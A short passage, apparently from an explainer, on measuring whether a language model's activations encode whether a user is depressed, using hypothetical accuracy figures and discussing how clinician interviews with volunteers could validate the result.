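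In the gender experiment, the original model served as the control and scored at chance because the messages contained no clues. Here the messages would contain clues, so the original model might already encode the state without any planting. Suppose word counts identify the depressed users 65% of the time, a method applied to the original model's activations identifies them 72% of the time, and the same method applied to the trained model identifies them 85% of the time. The 13 points between the two models come from the planting. The 7 points between the word counts and the original model are relevant to ordinary chatbots, although some of them might come from the method rather than the model.

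No one in such an experiment would actually be depressed, so it could show that a method can recover an estimate built from scattered hints, but not that real people's messages contain enough hints to form one. To test that, researchers would have to try the successful methods on volunteers who deny being depressed, and have a clinician interview them in the same week.
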